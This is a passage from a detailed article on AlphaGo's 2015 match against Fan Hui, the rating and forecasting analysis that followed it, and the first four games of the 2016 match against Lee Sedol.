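The referee was Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association, whose report appeared in the British Go Journal. Manning had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before DeepMind would tell him what the job was. To stay independent he took no fee, and DeepMind agreed to sponsor the 2016 London Open tournament instead. However, some association members were on the DeepMind team, according to the association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*.

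Manning played AlphaGo during the preliminary discussions and lost by about 17 points. He thought it was clearly dan strength but was not convinced it was professional strength, because it seemed to make a couple of elementary errors. He allowed that it might have been playing safe because it was ahead. He expected Fan to win, as he says in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Fan also expected to win. He told the news agency AFP, in *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016), that at the start he "never imagined I could lose".

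Fan chose the time limits and playing conditions in advance. Each morning he played a formal game, with an hour per player followed by three 30-second periods of overtime. Each afternoon he played an informal game with only the three overtime periods. All ten were even games under Chinese rules, with 7.5 points of komi. Fan played on an ordinary board. Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and 5 dan player, placed AlphaGo's stones and passed Fan's moves to the computer, and another DeepMind employee pressed the clock.

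### The five formal games

Fan played the first game quietly, and Manning thought he was trying to assess AlphaGo. When Fan invaded AlphaGo's side of the board, AlphaGo let him connect his stones to safety and got only a wall of limited use in return. Fan then relaxed a bit, and AlphaGo won narrowly after making a large gain in a corner late in the game. Fan had used his whole hour and reached his last overtime period, while AlphaGo had used about 45 minutes.

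Manning gives the margin as 1.5 points, and Silver and colleagues give 2.5. The scoring rules make 2.5 more likely. Under Chinese rules, a player scores a point for every stone on the board and every empty point those stones surround. The board has 361 points, so if every point belongs to one player or the other, the difference between the scores is odd. After komi of 7.5, White can therefore win by 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 and so on. White can't win by 1.5 unless the final position contains a neutral point that neither player can take. Manning also warned that he had not recorded all the details at the time and might have made errors.

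In the second game AlphaGo chose the large avalanche, a long, complicated corner opening that some professionals by then thought was better for White, the side Fan was playing. AlphaGo had no library of standard openings and worked the moves out for itself. It made a mistake that would have let Fan cut off and capture six black stones, but he pushed along the top edge instead. He then made a second error and spent a long time choosing between living in the corner and keeping his strength in the center. AlphaGo later stopped him from making a large territory in the center, and he resigned. Afterwards Fan thought he would do better with longer time limits, particularly because AlphaGo moved quickly, which left him less time to think during its turns.

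Fan was close to winning the third game. AlphaGo gave away a very large corner without getting enough for it, and Manning called one of its moves "particularly crass". A simple one-space jump should then have won Fan the game, but he tried for more with a diagonal move, which AlphaGo punished. He then failed to make his group in the top right completely safe. He was so upset with himself that he had to go out for a walk.

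In the fourth game Fan invaded where AlphaGo was too strong and had two weak groups to look after. Both survived, but in poor shape. Manning thought Fan should have given one of them up. The group was worth about 25 points, but Fan had another move worth nearly as much, and saving the group left a weakness that AlphaGo later exploited. Fan then made a mistake that allowed AlphaGo to start a ko, a position in which the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever if the rules didn't make each of them move elsewhere before taking it back. The player with more big threats usually wins the fight. Fan resigned when he saw that he couldn't win a later ko in the lower right corner. Manning also criticized AlphaGo for an attack that looked good locally but faced an area where Fan was already strong.

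The fifth game began with an opening that Fan and AlphaGo had already played on Monday and Wednesday afternoon, with Fan winning the first game and losing the second. This time he went wrong early. Then, when AlphaGo threatened to break out through his wall, he played what Manning called a "total waste of a move". He attacked one of AlphaGo's groups in the center, but AlphaGo had time to take points elsewhere before defending it. When the attack failed, Fan was more than 20 points behind, and he resigned.

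AlphaGo made serious mistakes in at least two of the five games, and a stronger professional would probably have punished them. Fan's mistakes were larger. He told Scientific American that people sometimes blunder because they are tired or want too much to win, whereas AlphaGo was so stable that it seemed "like a wall". He also said that after losing the first game he changed his strategy and fought more, which may explain the overplays in the third and fourth games.

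DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty, so the small margin in the first game doesn't mean that Fan came close to matching it. Manning noticed that AlphaGo was not very aggressive unless it was behind.

### The informal games

AlphaGo won the afternoon games by only three to two.

| Date | Formal game (morning) | Informal game (afternoon) |
|---|---|---|
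| 5 October | AlphaGo (White) by 2.5 points | Fan (Black) by resignation |
| 6 October | AlphaGo (Black) by resignation | AlphaGo (Black) by resignation |
| 7 October | AlphaGo (White) by resignation | AlphaGo (White) by resignation |
| 8 October | AlphaGo (Black) by resignation | AlphaGo (Black) by resignation |
| 9 October | AlphaGo (White) by resignation | Fan (White) by resignation |

Before the match, the two sides agreed that only the formal games would decide it, so 5–0 is the correct score. It is also the only score most readers saw. Silver and colleagues give 5–0 in the abstract and main text, and report the results of the five informal games only in the methods section and a table at the back. Science News's Rosen, in *Machine trumps man in strategy game Go*, reported "5 games to 0 in a formal match" and did not mention the informal games. But for estimating AlphaGo's strength,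 the agreement about the score doesn't matter, because the informal games were also even games between the same opponents in the same week.

Fan did better in the fast games, which is surprising because he thought more time would help him. But AlphaGo searches less when it has less time. The result may also have been luck. If two losses fall at random among AlphaGo's ten games, both land in the fast games 22% of the time.

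### What 5–0 and 8–2 imply

If a player scores a fraction w of the points against an opponent, the Elo formula, turned around, gives the rating gap that best fits the result:

gap = 400 × log10(w / (1 − w))

For all ten games, w is 0.8, so the gap is 400 × log10(4), or about 241 points. For the formal games alone, w is 1 and the formula gives an infinite gap, because a larger gap always makes winning every game more likely.

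A sweep still gives a lower bound on the gap in strength. If AlphaGo's chance of winning each game had been 55%, it would have won all five about 5% of the time, and with a smaller chance it would have done so less often. At the usual 95% confidence level, the formal games therefore show that AlphaGo was at least 34 Elo points stronger than Fan, but they are also compatible with a gap of 100, 400 or 1,000.

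| Games counted | Score | Best-fitting gap | AlphaGo's rating if Fan's is 2908 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal only | 3–2 | 70 | 2978 |
| All ten | 8–2 | 241 | 3149 |
| Formal only | 5–0 | No upper limit | At least 2942 |

The formal games are slightly better evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player. An equal opponent would win five out of five about one time in 32, and at least eight out of ten about one time in 18. All ten games together are much better evidence of how much stronger it was, because Fan's two wins make a huge gap unlikely. A player 800 points ahead would lose two or more games in fewer than one in 200 ten-game matches. Even so, the 95% interval for an 8–2 result is wide, from about 40 points weaker than Fan to about 635 points stronger.

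### The anchor at 2908

DeepMind used Fan to put its tournament ratings on a human scale. It set his rating at 2908, the goratings.org figure when DeepMind submitted the paper, and added all ten of his games to the tournament results. The version of AlphaGo that played him, which ran on many machines, was rated 3140. That is 232 points above Fan, close to the 241 that the 8–2 score alone would give. The single-machine version was rated about equal to Fan.

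The published ratings therefore include Fan's two wins, though the headline score of 5–0 does not. But only ten games, all against Fan, connect the programs' ratings to those of human players. If Fan's true rating was 100 points higher than 2908, every program's true rating was also 100 points higher than published.

Go Ratings recalculates past ratings as new games come in, and it now puts Fan at 3013 in August 2015, 105 points above the figure that DeepMind used. This doesn't mean that AlphaGo's rating should also rise by 105, because only the gaps between ratings matter and some of the change may be a shift in the whole list. The change does show how imprecise Fan's earlier rating was, since it was based on few games.

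Silver and colleagues state that DeepMind also ignored the difference in time limits. In the first formal game, AlphaGo played 136 moves in about 45 minutes, or roughly 20 seconds per move, compared with about five seconds in the tournament. AlphaGo was therefore probably somewhat stronger when it beat Fan in the mornings than when it played the other programs, though a single rating covers both.

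Chris Maddison, a Toronto doctoral student who co-wrote the paper, described the Fan games in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* as "an anchor, where we knew AlphaGo's strength in October". Fan was the only human opponent in DeepMind's published results, so any weakness he missed would not appear in AlphaGo's rating.

### A misprint in the formula

Readers who apply the paper's rating formula as printed will get wrong answers. Silver and colleagues print the probability that program a beats program b as

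P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp((e(b) − e(a)) / 400))

where e is a program's rating and exp is the exponential function, with base 2.718. With a gap of 230 points this gives 64%. But the same paper says that a 230-point gap corresponds to a 79% chance of winning, which is what the ordinary Elo formula gives, with 10 in place of exp.

The paper's results show that DeepMind calculated its ratings with base 10, although the printed formula uses exp. The many-machine AlphaGo was rated 250 points above the single-machine version and won 77% of the games between them, with a 95% interval of 70% to 82%. A 250-point gap predicts 81% with base 10, which is inside the interval, and 65% with exp, which is outside it. So the ratings are sound and only the printed formula is wrong. Anyone who used that formula to convert scores into ratings would get a gap of 555 points from Fan's 8–2 defeat instead of 241.

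### Fan Hui after the match

After the match, Fan advised DeepMind on AlphaGo's play and trained against the program at the company's London offices. In March 2016 he was a judge at its match with Lee Sedol in Seoul. The next year he co-wrote the paper on AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games.

In February 2016 Fan Hui won the European Professional Championship, beating all four opponents. Business Insider's *A Go player increased their global ranking by 300 places*, drawing on a Telegraph article, reported that he had risen from 600th to 300th in the world in three months and that he credited AlphaGo. The story spread as an early example of a program making a professional stronger.

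The evidence for this claim is weak. In the thread that longshanks had opened to discuss it, the member who had estimated Fan's record against Europeans called the jump to 300th a "meaningless blip" in the ratings. The site had already corrected Fan's rank to 521st. Fan had been the favorite in all four championship games, and by the site's current ratings he would have won all four about 19% of the time without improving at all. If he beat his European rivals 80% to 90% of the time, as that member thought, his chance of winning all four without improving was between 41% and 66%.

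Fan then lost his next six rated games. Five were expected losses to much stronger players. The other was to Jiang Mingjiu, a Chinese 7 dan who had lived in America for years, and Fan was a 72% favorite based on their ratings. The forum member conceded that Fan might have become a little stronger. But he would hardly show it in the international events he entered, the forum member pointed out, because they matched him with the best professionals in Asia, whom he could beat only by improving enormously, and seldom with the middling ones he might now have beaten.

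Go Ratings now puts Fan at 3013 in August 2015 and 3010 in April 2016, so its current estimate shows no improvement over the months when he trained against AlphaGo. The site lists no more of his games until 2 June 2026, when he was rated 2939 and lost to Zhang Junzhe.

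## What the win over Fan Hui was taken to say about Lee Sedol

On 27 January 2016 DeepMind published the Fan Hui result and announced that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in March. For the next six weeks, people used the first match to predict the second. Most Go players thought Lee would win easily. They judged the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 fairly accurately, but Lee would play a later version.

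### The claim in the paper

Silver and colleagues begin their paper's discussion by writing that AlphaGo "plays at the level of the strongest human players". A few paragraphs later they write that it has "finally reached a professional level in Go". The second claim is much weaker, because hundreds of professionals have almost no chance against the best few.

Their evidence supports only the weaker claim, because Fan was the only human player in it. They rated the version that beat him at 3140. Hacker News user ponta compared this rating with those on Go Ratings and found that it would put AlphaGo 279th in the world, while Lee was fifth at 3515. A member of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, copied the comment into a discussion there.

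People at DeepMind described the result in different ways that day. Silver and Hassabis wrote that they were "thrilled to have mastered Go". Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in October, told a computer-Go mailing list that the match with Lee would show whether there was finally a program "stronger than any human". Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticizes claims about AI, objected to talk of mastery in an essay quoted in Afflictor's *The Go Journey Is Still Not Over*. Marcus pointed out that Fan was ranked 633rd, and that nobody would say a robot had mastered tennis because it had beaten the 633rd-best professional.

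Nature received the paper on 11 November, about a month after the match, and accepted it on 5 January. DeepMind kept working on AlphaGo in the meantime, so the sentence about the strongest players may reflect what the company believed by then. Readers could check that claim only against the October games, which don't support it.

### Lee's expected score

Anyone with the paper, Go Ratings and the Elo formula could estimate Lee's chances. The gap was 3515 − 3140 = 375 points, so AlphaGo's chance of winning a single game was

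P = 1 / (1 + 10^(375/400)) = 1 / (1 + 8.66) = 10.4%

To win the match, AlphaGo needed at least three games out of five. If its chance in each game is p, and no game affects the next, its chance in the match is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p at 0.104, this comes to 0.9%. Lee could expect to win about four and a half games. The most likely score was 5–0 to Lee (58%), followed by 4–1 (33%).

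The forecaster on Good Judgment Open did only the first half of this calculation. An online calculator gave 10%, which the forecaster took as AlphaGo's chance of winning the match, when it was the chance of winning one game. The forecaster then added 5 points because AlphaGo was more likely than Lee to improve by March, and another 10 because the average forecast on the site was 55% and "the crowd is likely smarter than myself". The final figure of 25% was closer to the outcome than 0.9% because of the mistake and two adjustments unrelated to ratings.

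Even if AlphaGo had not improved after October, 0.9% was too low an estimate of its chance, because ten games against one opponent give only a rough rating. Suppose its true rating in October was equally likely to be 2940, 3140 or 3340. Its chance of winning the match would then be 0.04%, 0.9% or 12%, which average 4.4%.

### The distance from Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

Many Go players thought beating Fan Hui had been the easy part. Tilley (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, used Cho Chikun's career as a yardstick. Cho took six years to get from strong amateur to professional 1 dan, and about twelve more to start winning the biggest Japanese titles. Tilley had also met Murakami Bunsho, a leading amateur who had beaten several professionals in even games by 1970. Murakami said he would need a two-stone handicap to be confident of beating Sakata,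 one of the top professionals. Tilley guessed that Murakami had been at least as strong as Fan, and forecast that Lee would win 4–1.

One member replied that people could have said the same about Kasparov and ordinary grandmasters before Deep Blue. Another argued that people improve more slowly as they approach the limits of their brains, and that a machine's limits are different. Both replies are fair. Tilley's examples are decent evidence that the gap was large, which the ratings already showed, but Cho's twelve years are very weak evidence of how long a program would need to close it.

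A contributor to the math-fun mailing-list discussion *computer go player kicks human butt* argued that AlphaGo was probably weaker than Lee. Counting the informal games, AlphaGo had won only eight of its ten games against Fan, whereas Lee, who was 600 points above Fan, would probably have won all ten. The argument holds up, since a player with a 600-point lead would win all ten games about 73% of the time and lose two or more only about one time in 28.

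### Lee's forecast

Lee said in January that he was confident of winning. On 22 February he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, Associated Press). This was in line with the ratings, which implied a 91% chance of one of those two scores. He thought AlphaGo had been slightly weaker than him in the October games and had not had enough time to improve. He said the result of a match in a year or two would be very hard to guess.

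In early March, just after losing a game to Ke Jie in Shanghai, Lee went further in an interview, which a member of Tilley's thread translated from Korean. He said that AlphaGo was not really at professional level and that he could have given the October version two stones and still won. He knew it was playing huge numbers of games against itself every month, but still saw no way it could beat him yet. He regarded a 5–0 win as the natural result and 4–1 as an upset. In two years, he said, he would want three million dollars to play it instead of one million.

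The two-stone estimate was too harsh. By a rough conversion of 300 rating points a stone, it would put the October AlphaGo 600 points below Lee, about level with Fan, whom it had beaten in eight of ten games. Lee was probably judging by the mistakes he saw in the game records and giving little weight to the results.

Other top players agreed with him. According to a second Korean article that the same member summarized, Ke Jie, Park Junghwan and Iyama Yuta all expected Lee to win 5–0, but Hyung Gu Lynn, a professor of Asian studies, reports that Ke predicted 5–0 or 4–1.

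### What professionals saw in the game records

DeepMind had published the five formal games but not the five informal ones. In American Go E-Journal's *Myungwan Kim 9P to Analyze Fan Hui-AlphaGo games this Friday* (2016), Kim Myungwan, who had given MoGo nine stones in 2008 and was now a 9 dan, said AlphaGo's play had shocked him because it was like a human professional's. But when he went through the games, he found serious weaknesses in its play. In SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo “plays just like a human,” says top ranked Go player* (2016), he said AlphaGo did not seem to understand the value of sente, the initiative gained by making moves the opponent has to answer. He thought it would probably need a handicap against Lee, and that a win was "not going to happen" unless it improved a great deal by March.

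In American Go E-Journal's *Chinese Professionals React to the Historic AlphaGo Win* (2016), Shi Yue, a 9 dan, put AlphaGo at professional level but some way below the top, and thought the March match would not be easy for Lee. Ke Jie found the games "not that impressive" but was frightened that the program kept improving. He expected Lee to win in March but would not predict what would happen later. Li Zhe, a 6 dan, thought a program might beat the best humans in March or within a year.

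Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go software SmartGo, studied the professionals' commentaries and argued in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* (2016) that AlphaGo's move 31 in the second game against Fan Hui was a standard local move that did not suit the rest of the board. DeepMind could not easily fix such a mistake, because one more example would hardly change a network trained on 30 million positions. Kierulf also noted that the games had included only one ko, and no long, complicated one, so nobody outside DeepMind knew how AlphaGo would handle a ko of that kind.

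Lee's own explanation was that games between top professionals contain "twists" and "shakes" that nobody can put into numbers and that AlphaGo had never learned. One member of Tilley's thread took him to mean throwing a game into confusion when it is going badly. The member thought this might work because AlphaGo's search favors the moves that its policy network expects from a human, so it could miss a brilliant move that hardly any human would consider. Lee was known for finding such moves.

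There was also a dispute about whether the records showed Fan at his best. On Good Judgment Open, the forecaster Jean-Pierre thought Fan had not taken the match seriously and could have won more games. Fan told the Chinese commentators he had gone in wondering how many stones he could give the program. But he also said he had tried his best and was "completely destroyed mentally" by the third and fourth games. If so, the later games may make AlphaGo look somewhat stronger than it was, which would favor Lee.

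### Fast games and slow games

The rating of 3140 was calculated as if Fan's two wins, both in fast games, had come in slow ones. But slow games help AlphaGo, partly because the match version kept searching while its opponent was thinking. Lee's match would give each player two hours, twice as much as in the formal games against Fan.

The 0.9% estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning the match against Lee depends heavily on treating all ten games against Fan alike. AlphaGo won the slow games 5–0, a score that gives no finite rating, but a common rough correction adds one imaginary draw, making it 5.5 points out of 6. This puts AlphaGo 417 points above Fan, at about 3325 in slow games. Against Lee's 3515, it would then have a 25% chance in each game and a 10% chance in the match, about eleven times the estimate from the published rating. The correction is crude, and AlphaGo's weaker results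 in the fast games may have been partly luck.

In the Life in 19x19 thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*, a 12-kyu amateur posting as qianyilong immediately pointed to the informal games and concluded that AlphaGo struggled when time was short. Kierulf expected longer time limits in March to help it.

### Mistakes made while ahead

AlphaGo scores a narrow win the same as a large one, so its moves can look worse than they are. Suppose one move wins by 20 points 90% of the time and another wins by one point 95% of the time. On AlphaGo's scale from −1 to +1, the first is worth 0.80 and the second 0.90, so it plays the second. A professional who counts territory will mark this as a 19-point mistake. A program that is well ahead can make many of these apparent mistakes without danger of losing, and it is ahead more often against a weaker opponent. AlphaGo's games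 against Fan could therefore make it look weaker than it was.

On the day of the announcement, Hajin Lee, a Korean professional and secretary general of the International Go Federation, told the American Go E-Journal that she still doubted AlphaGo was strong enough for the world's top professionals, "but maybe it becomes stronger when it faces a stronger opponent". Few of the people who listed AlphaGo's errors seem to have allowed for this possibility. Kierulf (2016) raised the question in *Four More Games* on 9 March, after the first game in Seoul, when he wondered whether a move that a professional had called slack was really the safest way to protect a win.

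Playing safely with a lead can't explain all of AlphaGo's weak moves in the October games. Move 31 of the second game came too early for that, and in the third game Fan had a simple move that should have won. The program made real mistakes, and a player like Lee would have punished them.

### Five months of training

DeepMind also had five months to improve the program. The table shows AlphaGo's chances against Lee, rated 3515, for different gains over its own rating of 3140.

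| Gain since October | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 17% | 4% |
| 200 | 27% | 12% |
| 300 | 39% | 31% |
| 400 | 54% | 57% |
| 595 | 78% | 93% |

The last row comes from ratings that DeepMind published in 2017. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Fan at 3144 and the version that played Lee at 3739, a gain of 595 points, according to The Morning Paper's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Ratings of successive versions of one program can be inflated, as Leela Zero's were, so the gain against people may have been smaller. But even two-thirds of that gain would have made AlphaGo a slight favorite.

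Many people expected the program to improve, but they disagreed about how much. On the Life in 19x19 thread, Charles Matthews, who had spoken to Hassabis that week, wrote that DeepMind was training AlphaGo "as we speak". Several members had doubted that strong amateurs' games on KGS were good enough to prepare a program for Lee. Another member, macelee, replied that he had given DeepMind a collection of professional games in December, too late for the paper. On the mailing list, someone who signed as Hideki asked Huang when AlphaGo would gain 400 points, which is almost exactly what it needed.

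Kierulf wrote that by March DeepMind could train the value network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million, improve the fast policy used for rollouts, rebalance the two, add an opening library and use more computers. He expected a "significantly stronger" AlphaGo but still bet on Lee to win the match after losing a game or two. In *Go has fallen to computer domination?*, on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, a member called Laskos estimated from the history of similar programs that AlphaGo would gain at least 200 to 300 points in a year, and so would have bet on it in 2017 but not in March 2016. By the table, Lee would have remained the favorite even if AlphaGo had gained 300 points.

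According to Jean-Pierre, who found the argument convincing, Kim thought AlphaGo would stop improving if it played mostly against itself, and that it needed games against 9 dan professionals. But AlphaGo had already gained a lot from self-play before it met Fan, so there was no strong reason to think it had reached its limit.

### DeepMind's confidence as evidence

Only DeepMind could measure the new version by playing it against the October one, so its public statements were evidence of AlphaGo's progress, though the company had an interest in promoting it. Just before the match, Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud wrote in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* that DeepMind's engineers admitted the October program would have lost to Lee but maintained that the current one was much stronger. Cauwet and Teytaud thought this optimism might prove reliable, since nobody else could test the program.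 In February Hassabis told a scientific conference that AlphaGo was improving while he spoke, and called the coming match "our Deep Blue moment", Medill reported. Some others at DeepMind were more careful. David Silver said in Scientific American that people "have a lot of tricks up their sleeve" that the team could not train against. Chris Maddison later told Haikara that internal tests had given the team confidence, but that it did not know how strong AlphaGo was against a player of Lee's caliber.

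Forecasters on Good Judgment Open disagreed about how much weight to give this confidence. Jean-Pierre, whom the site classed as a superforecaster for an outstanding past record, started by giving AlphaGo a 1% chance and raised it to 5–10% to allow for improvement. Another member asked why DeepMind would offer a million dollars and choose a date only weeks away if its chances were that poor, when it could have waited until April or May. Jean-Pierre did not want to "read too much into" DeepMind's actions.

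That was probably a mistake. If a company with a winning program is five times as likely to make such a challenge as a company with a losing one, a 5% forecast should rise to 21%. The challenge is limited evidence, though, because a million dollars is little to Google and even a defeat would have brought publicity. For the challenge alone to raise the forecast from 5% to 65%, it would have to be about 35 times as likely from a company with a winning program.

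Experts were divided on whether AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook solved checkers, told Scientific American that this was "not yet a Deep Blue moment" and that the real achievement would be to beat a player "in the true top echelon". He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy, strong but inexperienced, and would have bet on Lee Sedol, though he thought DeepMind might succeed within a year or two. Hajin Lee at first thought the challengers must have no idea how strong Lee Sedol was, but gave each side a 50% chance after hearing more about AlphaGo.

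Go players favored Lee. In the poll attached to Tilley's thread, 80 of 113 voters (71%) chose him and 23 (20%) chose AlphaGo, with the rest undecided. The general public on Good Judgment Open favored AlphaGo, giving it a 55% chance in the first weeks and about 65% on 8 March. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) gives a final forecast of 98% from 571 forecasters, but the question stayed open until AlphaGo had won the first two games, so that figure doesn't show what people expected before the match. The public may have forecast better than the players because it knew less about Go. Players could see AlphaGo's mistakes in the game records, and gave them more weight than the fact that DeepMind had chosen the opponent and the date.

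Lee became less certain on the eve of the match. At a press conference on 8 March, DeepMind explained how AlphaGo worked, and Lee said that it might have acquired human intuition "to some extent" and that he should be a little more nervous, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. Yoon (2016), in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m*, reported that Lee no longer promised 5–0 because he might lose a game through a human mistake. He still expected to win the match.

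## The match with Lee Sedol, March 2016

Lee lost the first three games, and with them the match, then won the fourth and lost the fifth. The program he faced was much stronger than the one whose games he had studied.

### What had changed since October

DeepMind calls the Seoul version AlphaGo Lee. It searched the same way as the October version, with a policy network, a value network and rollouts. DeepMind listed the differences between the two versions in its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero.

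The main change was in the value network's training data. In October, the value network had been trained on games played by the policy network without search, a fairly weak player. For Seoul, DeepMind used fast games that the whole program played against itself, with search. It then repeated this several times. Each better value network made the program stronger, and the stronger program's games were better training data for the next value network.

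The networks were also larger, with 12 layers of 256 feature planes each (the October networks had 192), and DeepMind trained them for longer. It ran them on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips Google designed for neural networks, instead of the 176 GPUs it used in October. Outsiders did not know about the TPUs during the match. Martin Müller's lecture slides for the University of Alberta (2016), written between the fourth and fifth games, still list AlphaGo's hardware as about 1,200 CPUs and 200 GPUs.

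DeepMind also tuned the search settings automatically. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure that repeatedly tried a group of settings in 50 games against an untuned copy and used the results to choose which settings to try next. In two rounds of development before the match, the tuned program won 63.2% and 64.4% of games against the untuned one, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. If the two gains can be added, they account for about a third of the 595 points between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee in DeepMind's ratings.

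Another formula divided the two hours of thinking time among the moves. With it, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that spent a fixed 30 seconds on each move. (The same paper's abstract gives 66.5% as the gain from tuning the whole program, which is probably a slip.) The best formula saved the longest searches for around move 150, because AlphaGo's games against itself usually turned between moves 150 and 200.

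In May 2017 David Silver said that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three handicap stones, as Okun reported for the American Go E-Journal from a conference in Wuzhen, China. DeepMind had earlier put the figure at three to four. Silver warned that a handicap between programs doesn't necessarily translate to games against humans. Professionals at the conference suggested that this is because AlphaGo plays slackly when it is ahead, so AlphaGo Fan, starting with three extra stones, may let its opponent catch up when a human wouldn't. The figure therefore probably overstates how much AlphaGo had improved against people.

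### The conditions

The games took place at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul on 9, 10, 12, 13 and 15 March 2016, starting at 1 p.m. Google's running report on the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), gives the terms. The match consisted of even games under Chinese rules with 7.5 points of komi. Each player had two hours, then three 60-second overtime periods. The winner would receive a million dollars, which Google promised to charity if AlphaGo won. Lee also earned $150,000 for playing and $20,000 for each game he won.

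The two sides agreed to play all five games whatever the score. A normal best-of-five match stops when one side has three wins, so this one would have ended 3–0, before the game that AlphaGo lost.

AlphaGo did not learn during the match, so only Lee could adapt to his opponent between games. In the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a member reported that one of the developers had said in an interview that the same version would play the whole match.

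### Game one

Lee took Black and began by probing the program. Commentators thought his seventh stone was strange and meant to see how AlphaGo would handle an unfamiliar opening. Müller's slides describe his move 23 as an all-out test. AlphaGo fought back. It had played calmly against Fan Hui, but this time it started a fight early, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016).

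The game was close until move 102, when AlphaGo invaded Lee's area on the right side. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before answering. David Ormerod, who wrote about the match for the website Go Game Guru, thought Lee could still have won at that point and named Lee's move 129 as the losing move. Lee resigned after 186 moves with 28 minutes left on his clock, while AlphaGo had used nearly all its time.

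Lee told reporters that he had not expected to lose or to see AlphaGo play so perfectly, according to ZME Science (2016). The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player* reported that he still thought he had a good chance in the remaining games if he changed his opening moves.

### Game two and move 37

In the second game Lee played White and took fewer risks. On move 37, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, is ordinary against a stone on the third line. Against a stone on the fourth line, it lets White take territory along that line, which players traditionally consider too much to give away. Most professionals would not have thought of AlphaGo's move, and Lee took an unusually long time to reply.

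After the match, Google wrote that, according to its data, a human would play this move one time in 10,000. The number almost certainly comes from the policy network that DeepMind trained to imitate people, so "a human" probably means a strong amateur on KGS. A player choosing at random among the 325 empty points on the board would have played the move about thirty times as often. The estimate measures only how unusual the move was. AlphaGo had to use its search to judge whether the move was good.

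The formula for the search explains how AlphaGo could choose a move that its own policy network had nearly ruled out. With P at 0.0001, the bonus for an untried move (5 × P × √simulations) is only 0.005 after 100 simulations, but after a million it is 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale from −1 to +1. So a long search does get around to such a move. But the bonus shrinks with each visit to the move, and after nine visits it has dropped to 0.05. An improbable move therefore gets only a few looks, and unless those turn out well the search drops it. Move 37 must have looked good almost at once. (The constant 5 belongs to the October version, and DeepMind had since tuned it, but the principle is the same.)

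There is little evidence for the suggestion in the British Go Association's report that move 37 was the turning point. An Younggil, an 8 dan professional, called Lee's answer "exquisite" and thought that control of the game changed hands several times afterwards. Yoo Changhyuk, a 9 dan, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime. American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo's estimate favored it from about the middle of the game, while the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the commentators had made his team nervous. Lee, who was more than ten points behind when he resigned at move 211, said he had never felt he was leading.

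Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, credited this single move with showing that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. That is a large claim to base on one move. The move is also weaker evidence of AlphaGo's strength than the program's judgment of the second half of the game, which was better than the professionals'.

### Game three

Lee had Black again and played in his own style. He built a large framework (an area he hoped to turn into territory), waited for AlphaGo to enter it and attacked the invading stones, but the attack gained him too little. An Younggil thought that move 31 might already have lost the game, and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association considered the game over by move 35.

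Lee kept fighting, and at move 131 he began a complicated ko. AlphaGo, which had not faced one in the formal games in October, handled it easily, leaving the fight at move 148 to play a large move elsewhere. Lee resigned at move 176, which gave AlphaGo the match.

An and Ormerod concluded that AlphaGo was "simply stronger than any known human Go player". Lee apologized to the public. He said he had underestimated the program in the first game and missed chances in the second, and that the pressure in the third had been too much for him.

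### Game four and move 78

The first 11 moves repeated those of the second game. Lee, with White, then took territory along the edges and in the corners and let AlphaGo build a big framework in the center, which he planned to break into later. Go players call this approach amashi. According to a commentary in American Go E-Journal, Lee had been trying it since the second game without success. For a long time it seemed to be failing again, and by move 77 some commentators thought his position was lost.

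Move 78 was a wedge, a white stone between black stones in the middle of AlphaGo's framework, and it threatened to rescue the white stones trapped there. Gu Li, the Chinese professional who had played Lee in the ten-game match of 2014, called it a "divine move" and said he had not seen it coming. AlphaGo answered badly on move 79. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and the estimate stayed high until move 87, when it fell sharply. Hassabis reported the mistake and the delay on Twitter during the game.

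Several things went wrong for AlphaGo in turn. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a thread on Life in 19x19, Uberdude cites an interview in which Hassabis put the program's probability for the wedge at less than 1 in 10,000, the same figure as for move 37. As with move 37, the search would have tried it a few times at most. But the wedge works only if White follows it with a long, exact sequence, so those few tries would have ended badly for White and the search would have turned to other moves.

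When an opponent plays an expected move, AlphaGo can keep the analysis it has already done of the resulting position. It had done very little analysis of the position after this move, so it had to find an answer almost from scratch.

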